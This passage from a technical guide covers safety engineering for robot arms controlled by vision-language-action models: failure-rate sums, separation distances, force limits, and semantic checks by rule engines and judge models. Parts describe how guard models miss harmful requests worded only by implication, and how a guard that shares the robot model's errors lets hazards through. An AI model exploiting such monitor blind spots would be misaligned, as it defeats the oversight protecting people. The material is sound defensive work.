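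- **Power.** A voltage dip can upset two computers on one supply. Designers therefore use relays that need current to keep the drives on, brakes that springs close when power fails, and a monitor that trips on low voltage.
- **Settings.** If both paths read one calibration file, an error in it shifts the robot's motion and its work-area limit together. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires checksums and protection against unauthorised changes for safety parameters. A VLA update should have no access to them.

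Independence also matters inside the stop function, which often has two channels, either of which can stop the arm. Engineers describe shared failures with a factor β, the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that disable both channels at once. If each channel has an undetected dangerous failure rate λ and a technician tests it every T hours, then approximately

PFHd = (1 − β)² · λ² · T + β · λ

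If each channel has a failure rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and is tested yearly, two fully independent channels have a combined failure rate of 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If 2% of failures are shared (β = 2%), the combined rate rises to 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. At β = 10% it is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, almost all of it from shared failures. At β = 100% it is 10⁻⁶ per hour, the same as for a single channel.

The designer can't use the formula to measure how independent the VLA is from the stop, because the VLA has no meaningful failure rate (λ). Instead of estimating the effect of the parts they share, the designer has to remove those parts.

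### The separation distance

In speed and separation monitoring, the safety controller slows or stops the arm so that it is stationary before an approaching person can reach it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, give the required distance S in a form equivalent to

S = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the reaction time before braking starts, and T_s is the time the arm then takes to stop. B is the braking distance. C is how far a body part can get past the edge of the detection zone before the sensor responds, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

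For the example arm, v_h is 1.6 m/s, v_r is 1.0 m/s, T_r is 0.1 s and T_s is 0.3 s.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the arm stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Arm's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Braking distance | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance | assumed | 0.20 m |
| Measurement uncertainty | assumed | 0.10 m |
| **Total** | | **1.19 m** |

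More than half the distance comes from the person's movement, so a shorter stopping time helps more than a more precise scanner.

The intrusion allowance depends on where the scanner is. The 0.20 m allowance is plausible if the detection zone is at counter height and detects the hand. A scanner near the floor detects legs, and a hand can be an arm's length ahead of them. For a horizontal zone 0.3 m above the floor, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 sets the allowance at 1.08 m, which raises the total to 2.07 m.

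Braking also changes with wear and payload. In an example by Yang and colleagues, the required distance grows from 1.90 m to 2.86 m when the brakes weaken, the reaction slows and the sensing becomes less certain. The drop in braking deceleration from 2.0 m/s² to 1.2 m/s² accounts for 0.70 m of the increase. The maker should measure the stop with the heaviest payload, in the worst arm position, and repeat the measurement during the robot's life.

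The arm does not have to stop as soon as somebody comes within 1.19 m. If it brakes equally hard at lower speeds, the same formula gives the highest speed allowed at each distance:

| Distance to the person | Highest arm speed |
|---|---|
| 1.19 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.78 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.52 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.46 m or less | 0 |

The robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a simpler rule, in which speed rises linearly with distance from the edge of an inner protective field to the edge of an outer warning field. If the example arm followed this rule from standstill at 0.46 m to full speed at 1.19 m, it would stay below the permitted speed at every distance in between.

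### The same distance with the VLA in the stop path

If the maker omits the scanner and relies on the VLA to stop the arm when it detects a person, a hand that comes into view may not affect the arm's motion for 1.2 s. During that time the person covers another 1.92 m and the arm another 1.20 m, so the required distance grows from 1.19 m to 4.31 m. The arm would have to stand still whenever anybody was within 2.38 m, and few kitchens have room for that.

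Dropping old chunks early cuts the extra delay to 0.4 s and the distance to 2.23 m, but only if the model recognises the person every time and inference never takes longer than 0.2 s. Each additional 0.1 s of delay adds 0.26 m. Yang and colleagues point out that a 99th-percentile latency below the deadline does not guarantee that every chunk arrives on time. At 3,600 chunks an hour, up to 36 could still be late.

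### How the formula compares with the standards

Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO moved the separation formulas from ISO/TS 15066 into Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, a normative annex. An integrator who uses speed and separation monitoring at the packing bench must therefore follow the formulas.

ISO 13855, the general standard on positioning safeguards, arranges the terms differently. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, the 2024 edition uses this formula for a moving hazard:

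S = K · T + D_DS + S_M + Z

K is the person's speed, T the whole response time, D_DS the intrusion allowance, now called "reaching distance", S_M the movement of the hazard, and Z a supplement for factors such as measurement uncertainty. For the example arm, K · T is 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m, and S_M is 0.25 m, the arm's travel before and during braking. With the same 0.3 m of allowances, the result is again 1.19 m.

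The agreement depends on how the calculation treats acceleration and approach speed. It sets the term in S_M for acceleration during the response time to zero. That is correct only if a safety function limits the robot arm to 1.0 m/s, since the VLA might otherwise command a faster motion during that time. Pilz also gives 2.0 m/s as the approach speed for hands and arms. This would make the distance 1.35 m, but the standard allows 1.6 m/s when the distance calculated at 2.0 m/s exceeds 0.5 m.

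ISO 10218-2:2025 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, so anyone who uses the 2024 formula in a bench file should explain why. Neither edition fully covers the use of cameras. The German accident insurers' association DGUV notes that the standard has no specific instructions for positioning three-dimensional detection zones, and that stereo cameras need further allowances.

The limits of ISO 13855's scope are more serious in the kitchen. The standard covers only people aged 14 and over and does not consider running, jumping or falling (ISO, 2024). A grandchild running at 3 m/s would need a separation distance of 1.75 m instead of 1.19 m, and a resident who loses her balance beside the counter may already be too close for any stop to help.

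### Power and force limiting

Separation monitoring cannot be used when the arm presses down a flap that a packer is holding. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the contact force and pressure below set limits. This method also limits the robot's speed (*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, 2025).

The limits depend on whether the body part can recoil. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition keeps the values from ISO/TS 15066 in an informative annex. For the back of the hand and the breastbone, they are:

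| | Back of the hand | Breastbone |
|---|---|---|
| Force when clamped | 140 N | 140 N |
| Pressure when clamped | 190 N/cm² | 120 N/cm² |
| Force in free contact | 280 N | 280 N |
| Pressure in free contact | 380 N/cm² | 240 N/cm² |
| Stiffness of the body region, k | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Effective mass of the body region, m_H | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Highest arm speed from the free-contact force | 1.35 m/s | 0.54 m/s |

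The last row follows from a simple model in which the energy of the collision compresses a spring. If m_R is the robot's effective mass, the peak force is

F = v · √(k · μ), where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

ISO/TS 15066 estimates m_R as half the moving mass plus the payload, or 15 kg for the example arm. At 1.0 m/s, the arm hits a free hand with about 208 N, which is within the limit, and the chest with about 522 N, which is nearly twice the limit. The force on the chest is higher because the chest has the mass of the trunk behind it, while a free hand is light and moves out of the way.

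A small contact area can make pressure the stricter limit. IBF Solutions notes that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for broad, padded surfaces. If the 208 N acts on the hand through a gripper edge with a contact area of 0.5 cm², the pressure is 416 N/cm², which is too high. Rounding the edge to increase the contact area to 1 cm² lowers the pressure to 208 N/cm².

Clamping requires a much lower speed because a hand trapped against the bench cannot recoil, so the whole 15 kg has to stop against it. The 140 N limit then gives a speed of 0.13 m/s, and the safety function must also stop the motors from pushing after contact. A soft cover with a stiffness of 25 N/mm halves the calculated force on a free hand at 1.0 m/s, to 104 N, provided that the cover does not compress fully.

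Yang and colleagues describe the spring model as a preliminary bound that cannot replace contact tests. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-2 now requires the integrator to measure forces and pressures, and to assess contact with the head and face specifically. For the kitchen, the calculated speeds are at best upper bounds, because the limits are meant for working adults. These speeds are also no use for assessing a knife in the gripper, because its tip has almost no contact area.

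### Adding up the failure rates

With the scanner and controller values used earlier and an invented one for the example arm's drives, the sum for its stop function is:

| Part of the stop function | PFHd (per hour) |
|---|---|
| Laser scanner | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Safety controller | 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Drive-level stop and brakes | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **Total** | **3.0 × 10⁻⁷** |

The total is within the PL d band, but the whole function also cannot have a higher performance level than its lowest-rated part.

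Suppose milk cartons cause the scanner to stop the arm too often, and the maker adds a camera network that can cancel the stop when it detects no person. The network is now in series with the scanner, because the arm stops only if both respond. The table has no value for the network, so it has no total either.

A moderate amount of testing cannot fill the gap. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Adding that rate to the table would make the total about a thousand times larger, which is too high even for PL a, the lowest performance level.

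If the same network can only request additional stops and cannot block or delay the scanner's signal, the scanner, safety controller and drives still form a complete stop function with a PFHd of 3.0 × 10⁻⁷. For a reviewer, the wiring diagram therefore matters more than the network's test results.

A conventional sensor doesn't guarantee a valid total either. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* found that established methods could evaluate the light curtain and the safety controller, but it had no validated PFHd for the robot's own reaction to the stop signal. It therefore made no claim of a certified PL e for the whole system. (Legged robots have the further problem that stopping can make them fall.)

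### Control barrier functions

A protective stop interrupts the task, even when a small correction would have been enough. A control barrier function is a way to calculate that correction. The designer defines a quantity h that is positive or zero in every safe state, and a filter then changes the model's command as little as possible while preventing h from falling below zero. For a command u_model, the filter chooses the command u that

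minimises ‖u − u_model‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ · h

The constant γ sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary.

For a simplified example, let h be the distance d to a motionless person minus 0.3 m, with γ = 2 per second. The arm may approach at no more than 2 × (d − 0.3) m/s, with d in metres, so the limit at 0.7 m is 0.8 m/s. If the VLA commands 1.0 m/s towards the person, the filter reduces it to 0.8 m/s, but it leaves a command of 0.5 m/s or a sideways movement unchanged. If the person instead walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the arm must retreat at 0.8 m/s to meet the same condition at that distance.

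This version ignores reaction time and braking. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both by defining h as the smallest predicted distance between person and robot during a complete stop, minus a required minimum of 0.25 m. The prediction uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, whereas the usual formula assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed. It also assumes a reaction time of 0.15 s and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s².

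Two filters were tested in simulation and on a UR10e, an industrial arm from Universal Robots. The first could push the arm off its path to avoid a person. The second could also slow the arm along its path, and it limited how far each joint could deviate. On the real robot, the mean deviation was 2.3 cm with the first filter and 1.1 cm with the second.

The second filter seems better suited to a VLA. An arm pushed well off its path may end up in a pose the model wasn't trained on, and π0 succeeded in only 6% of runs when testers changed the robot's starting pose. An arm that dodges sideways could also swing a hot pan into a cupboard.

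Parma and colleagues conclude that their method mathematically guarantees safety. In their test on the real robot, however, h was sometimes negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person had approached faster than the arm could reverse. They suggest a larger minimum distance to deal with this.

The guarantee holds only if the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop. A robot with these figures needs 0.55 s to stop from 1.0 m/s. In that time, a hand that starts from rest and reaches 2 m/s in 0.2 s covers 0.9 m, so the required minimum of 0.25 m is much too small.

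The filter also has no PFHd. A camera system tracked 18 points on the person's body, and a Python program on a desktop processor calculated the corrections 500 times a second. In 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour, the program found no solution in time and repeated the previous command. These lapses may be harmless, but nobody has graded the tracker or the program. On the example arm, such a filter could act before the graded stop and make it trigger less often, but the file should credit the risk reduction to the stop.

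### The Safe-ROS trial

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, tried the separate safety path on a small wheeled robot, the AgileX Scout Mini, intended for inspecting nuclear stores. Conventional navigation software drove the robot. A separate program read the laser distance sensor and sent a stop request when an obstacle came within 5 cm. A third program passed on the navigation commands, but sent zero speed instead if it received a stop request.

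The paper proves two properties. First, whenever the stop program records that an obstacle is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. Second, in a model of the software that passes on the commands, a stop request always produces a zero-speed command. In simulation the stop program intervened several times, and in the laboratory the robot stopped every time somebody placed or moved an obstacle within the threshold. The paper does not give the number of trials.

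The proofs are useful because they cover every possible sequence of events in the models, which no test could. However, "eventually" sets no time limit, and neither proof covers the sensor, the brakes or the distance the robot needs to stop. With the example arm's reaction time and braking, 5 cm would be enough to avoid a stationary obstacle only at speeds up to 0.33 m/s. It would not be enough for a person walking towards the robot.

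Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the two paths were not fully independent. The paths used different programming languages but shared the laser sensor and the computer. A failed sensor could therefore give the navigation wrong data and disable the stop at the same time. The intended final design has separate computers and redundant sensors.

### Do the limits make the robot too slow?

Critics of separation monitoring have good evidence that a crude version can greatly reduce productivity. Parma and colleagues compared their filters with a standard speed limit in a 15,000 s simulation that used recorded human movements.

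| Method | Completed laps | Waypoints reached | Mean speed relative to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speed limit | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Filter that leaves the path | 994 | 62.9% | not applicable |
| Filter that also slows the arm | 789 | 92.9% | 81% |

The second filter completed 19 times as many laps as the standard limit. Part of that gap is unexplained, because the standard method should have completed roughly 146 laps at 15% of the planned speed, judging by the second filter's results. The simulation often put a person near the robot, and the second filter's gain depends on trusting the tracker's measurements of how that person moves. The standard method can slow work greatly in a busy shared space, but this simulation does not establish how much it would slow work at a typical bench.

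For the packing bench, the maker can use where people stand to estimate the arm's loss of average speed. If a packer is 0.8 m away for 40% of the shift and beyond 1.19 m for the rest, the arm can average 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.81 m/s, a loss of 19%. If the packer is within 0.46 m for that 40%, the loss is 40%. Moving the carton stack half a metre may recover more output than a better model would. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes recording where people stand, then adjusting the fields and comparing the cost, cycle time and floor space.

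Force limiting can recover some of the rest. If contact tests confirm the calculation, the arm could keep moving near a packer at up to 0.54 m/s instead of stopping, provided that only free contact with the hand or chest is possible.

The objection matters little in the kitchen, where the arm makes ten 30-second trips a day and halving its speed would add five minutes of movement. A more relevant comparison is with an arm that relies on its VLA to notice people, which would have to stand still whenever somebody was within 2.38 m to meet the same separation requirement. The arm with the scanner can keep moving until the person is 0.46 m away.

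## Software that checks the model's plans and actions before they run

A resident asks the example arm for water. The arm picks up the bleach instead, carries it along the counter at 0.2 m/s and places it in her hand. Force limiting is active, as any handover requires, and the motion stays within every limit on speed, force and work area, so no safety function described so far stops it.

Software can reject this action only if it has information about the bottle's contents or the plan's consequences. Researchers have tried four main approaches: formal rules applied to a plan, written rules compiled into guards, a learned predictor that scores each action, and a second language model that acts as a judge.

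### Formal rules applied to a plan

Temporal logic expresses rules about the order of events. G means "always", U means "until" and ¬ means "not", so two kitchen rules might read:

- G ¬over(hob): the arm never moves over the hob;
- ¬pour(kettle) U present(cup): the arm does not pour from the kettle until a cup is there.

Software turns each rule into a small state machine and feeds it the events in the plan one by one. If an event leads to a forbidden state, the software rejects the plan.

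Checking only the actions listed in a plan fails when the plan leaves out an event. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to go to a hall. Its plan contains only `goto(hall)`, which passes the check even though the shortest route crosses a forbidden construction area. GARV therefore adds an action contract, which lists every route an action may take on a map of the building and every side effect it may have. It then checks them all against the rule and returns either a certificate that they comply or a route that breaks the rule. If the robot can be made to follow a chosen route, GARV can instead return the most efficient safe one.

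In a test of 28 plans on fixed maps, GARV found all 12 hazards that the short plans had hidden, rejected two openly unsafe plans and accepted all 14 safe ones. Each rule check took less than 1 ms, not counting the time to compute the routes. Because Das and colleagues built the 12 cases to contain hidden hazards, the result shows that the method works as designed, but not how often it would catch a hazard in use.

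A second test used plans from a language-model planner and rules from RoboGuard, the monitor introduced in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025). In five of the 14 cases, the monitor returned no verdict because it could not read the format of the planner's inspection commands. A maker has to decide in advance how to handle a plan that gets no verdict, and the cautious choice is to reject it.

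The certificate is reliable only if the map and the contract are accurate. If the map labels the bleach "water", a plan to serve it will pass even a correctly written rule against serving chemicals. An engineer can write an accurate contract for `place(mug, shelf)` if a conventional program carries out the motion, but an end-to-end VLA may produce any motion within the joint limits. An accurate contract for the VLA would have to include all of those motions, and the check would then reject every plan.

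### Written rules compiled into guards

Most safety knowledge exists as ordinary sentences in manuals and on labels. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a fine-tuned language model to translate such sentences into a fixed form. For the rule "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations", the form records the two incompatible substances (hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach), the actions concerned (pour, transfer, mix), the condition to check and the response (block the action). Conventional code then checks each proposed action against the form, and no language model runs while the robot is moving.

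The researchers replayed 100 scripted laboratory scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. The guards caught 41 of the 70 unsafe scenarios and wrongly intervened in 7 of the 30 safe ones. With hand-checked translations, they caught 54 and wrongly intervened in 4. The 16 unsafe scenarios they still missed needed kinds of rules that the form cannot express, such as rules that track a reaction that gives off heat.

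These two kinds of miss need different remedies. Because the translation happens before the robot runs, an engineer can review every rule once and recover most of the 13 translation failures. The other 16 require new code. (The paper's headline fall in unsafe events, from 39.5% to 23.8%, compares the final translator with an untuned one. It doesn't compare a guarded robot with an unguarded one.)

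In a separate pouring test with a deliberately weak controller, the complete system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. A control step took about 50 ms with or without it. The most effective single component was a filter on position and joint speed, which cut violations to 0.9 per run without using any chemical information. All of these tests were simulated, and the software had a list of every container's contents, volume and temperature, which a kitchen arm does not have.

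### A learned predictor for each action chunk

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks the motion itself, so it also suits an end-to-end VLA. A second network receives the instruction, the image, the joint positions and the proposed action chunk, and estimates the probability that the chunk is acceptable. If the estimate is below a threshold, the VLA generates another chunk from new random numbers.

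On about 100,000 simulated chunks, the predictor rejected 98.0% of the invalid ones and 4.9% of the valid ones. Each check took 184 ms on average. The predictor also raised the average task success of a rather weak VLA from 30.8% to 37.6%.

The example arm executes 3,600 chunks an hour, so with a false-alarm rate of 4.9%, the predictor would reject about 177 valid chunks an hour. If a dangerous command occurs once in 100 hours, there would be about 17,700 false rejections for each justified one. Most false rejections would only require a second attempt, but there would be too many for anyone to usefully review as warnings.

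Checking also adds delay. The example arm would take 0.38 s to compute and check a chunk instead of 0.2 s, so a hand that appears just after an image is taken could go unnoticed for 1.38 s, and a rejected chunk adds another 0.38 s. Li and colleagues point out that such delay can make a correct intervention useless.

Pre-VLA has further weaknesses as a safety measure. It is switched off for the first 20 steps, and after five rejected attempts it runs the candidate with the best score anyway. A kitchen arm would need a different last resort. More fundamentally, the training labels come from a network that estimates progress on the task, with penalties for collisions and drops, so if the task is to serve someone bleach, serving it smoothly counts as good progress.

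### A second language model as judge

General vision-language models have learned from text about common hazards, such as the danger of drinking bleach. In the HazardArena tests, Chen and colleagues had one such model, Qwen3-VL-32B, check the instruction and the scene and replace the robot's action with a hold if it judged the task unsafe. It caught 83% of the unsafe scenarios overall and 73% of those with chemical hazards, and it wrongly stopped 14% of the safe ones. Given only the instruction, it caught 92% of the unsafe scenarios but stopped 25% of the safe ones.

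The judge produced a verdict at the start and then about every 20 steps, and the robot did not pause for it. If each step is one of the example arm's 50 commands per second, the tool can travel about 0.4 m between verdicts, plus the distance it covers while the judge computes the next one.

HazardArena's instructions state the danger openly. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested whether guards also catch instructions that only imply it. The study gave five simulated kitchen tasks a harmful purpose, worded in implied, direct and blunt versions. In one task, the robot puts cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. Three text guards flagged 92% to 98% of the blunt versions. Of the implied versions, one guard flagged 6% and the other two flagged none, although human annotators recognised the intent in 82%. π0.5 completed about 95% of the tasks however the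 harm was worded. Stricter thresholds helped, but to flag more than half of the implied versions, most guards also had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions.

Few care-home residents would deliberately ask a robot to cause harm, but a resident can request something dangerous by mistake, using no harmful words. If a resident says "Pour the blue bottle into my glass" without knowing that the bottle holds something poisonous, a guard that reads only the sentence cannot detect the danger.

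A model that checks for unsafe situations should give early warnings as well as classify accurately. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 34,912 recorded frames from mobile robots. Qwen classified the situations best overall, but InternVL gave better early warnings in several configurations. Because the frames were recorded, the robots could not respond to warnings, so the study does not show how many collisions either model would have prevented.

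Sometimes it is better for the software to ask the user than to judge an action itself. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo, a planner that scores several possible next actions and keeps those above a threshold calibrated on examples with known answers. If only one action remains, the robot executes it; otherwise, it asks the user. This bounds the risk of failure as long as new requests resemble the examples. The method would suit the packing bench but is less suited to a resident with dementia, who may confirm the wrong bottle.

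| Check | Test | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases rejected | Delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic, Das and colleagues | 28 plans on fixed maps | 14 of 14 | 0 of 14 | Under 1 ms for the rule check | Map and action contract are correct |
| Compiled rules, Yang, Ji and colleagues | 100 scripted laboratory scenarios | 41 of 70 | 7 of 30 | Small | Contents of every container are known |
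| Learned predictor, Sun and colleagues | About 100,000 simulated chunks | 98.0% | 4.9% | 184 ms | Poor task progress indicates danger |
| Judge model, Chen and colleagues | Simulated household scenes | 83% | 14% | New verdict about every 20 steps | Image and words reveal the hazard |

The percentages do not rank the four methods, since each test counted different things as unsafe.

### Separate guards or a safer model

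Kim and colleagues argue that robots in open settings need guards that are separate from the model. If the only safeguards are inside the model, nothing checks its mistakes before they reach the motors. Catastrophic failures are also rare in training data, so the model learns least about them. A separate guard can be tested and updated without retraining the model.

One proposal is to use two gates, one for plans and one for motion, that exchange information. In its example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop with the pan still in its gripper. Instead, the plan gate lets the robot continue if the motion gate can keep 1.0 m of clearance, rather than the 0.3 m that would be enough to avoid a collision.

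Some argue that developers should instead train safety into the model, which adds no delay. Chen and colleagues found that refusal training cut the share of dangerous simulated runs in which π0 reached the point of imminent harm from 61% to 6%, without reducing its performance on safe tasks. To achieve a comparable effect, their judge model had to stop one in seven safe scenarios.

The refusal training worked least well on lookalike scenes, which suggests that the model had partly learned surface patterns. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) adds that a model trained not to do one thing may do something else that is unsafe, such as dropping the bottle it is holding. Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour. They also accept that a guard built on a large model may be slow and may share training data, and therefore failures, with the model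 it checks.

Their case for a guard is strongest for physical limits, where the guard can be conventional. For semantic hazards, they show that training alone leaves no barrier, but this doesn't show that a learned guard is reliable. A maker should probably use both a learned judge and refusal training, since the two failed on different scenes.

### What credit the check can earn

None of these checks has a PL or SIL, so none can be included in the PFHd sum or used to lower a required performance level. They can reduce the number of dangerous commands that reach the safety functions and, more importantly, the number of dangerous commands that those functions do not cover.

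Suppose better training has brought the example arm's dangerous commands down to one in 100 hours, or 10⁻² per hour. Its stop function has a PFHd of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ and covers 90% of those commands. The other 10%, such as the bleach, occur at

10⁻² × 0.1 = 10⁻³ per hour

That is once in 1,000 hours, and over two thousand times the stop function's own failure rate.

Now add a semantic check that catches 95% of the remainder. If its misses are independent of the model's errors, 5 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous commands per hour still get through. But suppose that a share s of the remaining commands comes from mistakes that the check also makes, such as reading the same label wrongly. It misses all of those and 5% of the rest:

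rate = 10⁻³ × (s + 0.05 × (1 − s))

The last column below assumes 1,000 kitchen arms that each move for five minutes a day, or about 30 hours a year.

| Shared mistakes, s | Rate per hour | Multiple of the stop function's PFHd | Commands per year in 1,000 kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No semantic check | 10⁻³ | 2,257 | 30 |
| 0 (independent) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 113 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 327 | 4.4 |
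| 30% | 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 756 | 10 |
| 50% | 5.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,185 | 16 |
| 100% | 10⁻³ | 2,257 | 30 |

These commands won't always injure somebody, since a resident may notice the smell. But even a 10% overlap lets through nearly three times as many of them as an independent check would.

An assessor should also ask which commands the developer measured the 95% over. If it was all dangerous commands, the check misses 5% of 10⁻², or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. In the worst case, the stop function covers none of these missed commands either. The check then catches only half of the dangerous commands that the stop function doesn't cover, even though the 95% figure is correct.

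### Evidence on shared blind spots

Nobody seems to have measured s for a VLA and its guard, but studies of language models suggest that it is well above zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more so when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A more capable guard will miss fewer hazards, but a larger share of those it misses may be hazards the VLA also misses.

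Buying the judge from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider, which conflicts with the 2025 result on developers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. These studies used text tasks, so they give reason to doubt independence but don't provide a number for the table.

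Some designers hide the planner's reasoning from the judge. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), the planner explains how its plan avoids harm, but the system never passes this explanation to the judge. The judge in *PerceptTwin* (2026) sees the user's request and a simulated copy of the scene before and after the plan. Both measures make it harder for a persuasive but wrong explanation to mislead the judge, but they don't help if the scene description is already wrong, for example if it labels bleach as water.

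The catch rate also depends on the robot model. *SAGE* (2026) reports that a check on planned actions raised the success rate of individual steps by 10.7 percentage points for an unguarded planner. For a planner with more structure, the gain was only 1.6 points and was not statistically significant. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) makes a similar point about chat models. The maker therefore has to test the check on dangerous commands that this VLA produces, and repeat the test after retraining.

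To support a catch rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the check must catch 59 independent commands in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. At 10⁻³ uncovered commands per hour, collecting 59 takes about 59,000 hours of operation. Staging the scenes is faster but has the same weakness as staged tests of a person detector.

The maker can report the measured catch rate and the assumed overlap in the file as evidence about residual risk. To get a grade, the maker needs a check without learned parts. The compiled rules come closest because conventional code applies them. If a barcode reader at the gripper identifies each bottle, the safety controller can enforce "no chemicals in the gripper while somebody is within reach", and engineers can grade that function like any other. The controller would have to treat a bottle with no readable barcode as a chemical.

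## Robots for which stopping is itself dangerous

The safety functions described so far all stop the arm and cut power to its drives. This suits most machines, because a machine without energy cannot start moving again and needs no working computer to stay still. But some robots can hurt people by stopping or losing power, so their makers have to design a different safe state.

### Stop categories

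IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The table follows Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*. The drive functions in the first two rows come from SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*.

| Category | What happens | Power afterwards | Drive function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Off | Safe torque off (STO) |
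| 1 | The drives bring the machine to a controlled stop, then power goes off | Off | Safe stop 1 (SS1) |
| 2 | The drives bring the machine to a controlled stop and hold it there | On | Safe stop 2 (SS2) |

The example arm's protective stop is Category 1. ABB's IRC5 robot controller also defaults to Category 1 and removes drive power after about one second, according to its manual, *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

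A humanoid needs power to stand, so it matters whether a stop can leave the power on. An emergency stop cannot be Category 2, which leaves the power on, but a protective stop can be if a safety function monitors the standstill. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* is therefore too broad in ruling out Category 2 for any shutdown in the event of danger.

### When cutting the power causes harm

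A humanoid robot can fall when it stops. Prather and Keller (2025) explain in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that locking the joints does not help, because the locked pose may be unbalanced. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group, which examined what standards these robots need, put the average current model at 163 cm and 66 kg. A robot of that size releases roughly 500 J when it falls, nearly 70 times the kinetic energy of the example arm's effective mass moving at 1.0 m/s.

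**A gripper that loses power can drop its load or keep hold of a hand.** A suction gripper lets go of a box when its pump stops. ISO/TR 20218-1, ISO's guidance on grippers, therefore recommends that a gripper keep hold of its load when power is lost. A spring can keep the fingers closed without power, but it also keeps them closed on a trapped hand. The designer has to limit the spring's force and provide a release that someone can operate without power. The arm's brakes need such a release too, since they can pin a forearm against a cupboard.

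If a robot arm freezes with a kettle tilted over a cup, the water keeps pouring. At 50 ml a second, a cup with 50 ml of space left overflows after one second. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define approved exit states for such actions, because stopping midway can create risks of its own.

### A humanoid behind a light curtain

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, four Siemens researchers tested how far the usual reliability calculation applies to a robot that balances. A Unitree G1 humanoid walked between two stations along a conveyor, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube. The conveyor enclosed most of the 3 m by 1.5 m cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

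When someone breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop message to the robot by radio. The protocol, PROFIsafe, numbers and checks the messages, and the robot also stops if they do not arrive in time. Software on the robot's ordinary onboard computer then tells the walking program to halt the robot and keep it balanced. The robot cannot move again until a person resets the system.

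The researchers compared this arrangement with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop:

| Part of the stop | PFHd in the reference design | In the humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Established methods apply |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Established methods apply |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ (two contactors cut the power) | No value |
| **Total** | **7.35 × 10⁻⁹, PL e** | **None** |

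The reference values only illustrate the method, and the cell needs its own calculation from the installed devices. The humanoid cell uses the radio link, the onboard computer and the balancing program instead of contactors, which are heavy-duty relays with known failure data. The combined failure rate of the link, computer and program is unknown, so the study claims no performance level (PL) for the complete stop.

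The study also breaks down the response time:

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module | 4–10 ms | Configuration |
| Safety controller cycle | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Radio message | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Measurement; configuration |
| Reception on the robot | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
| Robot reaches a balanced stand | 300–1,000 ms | Measurement |

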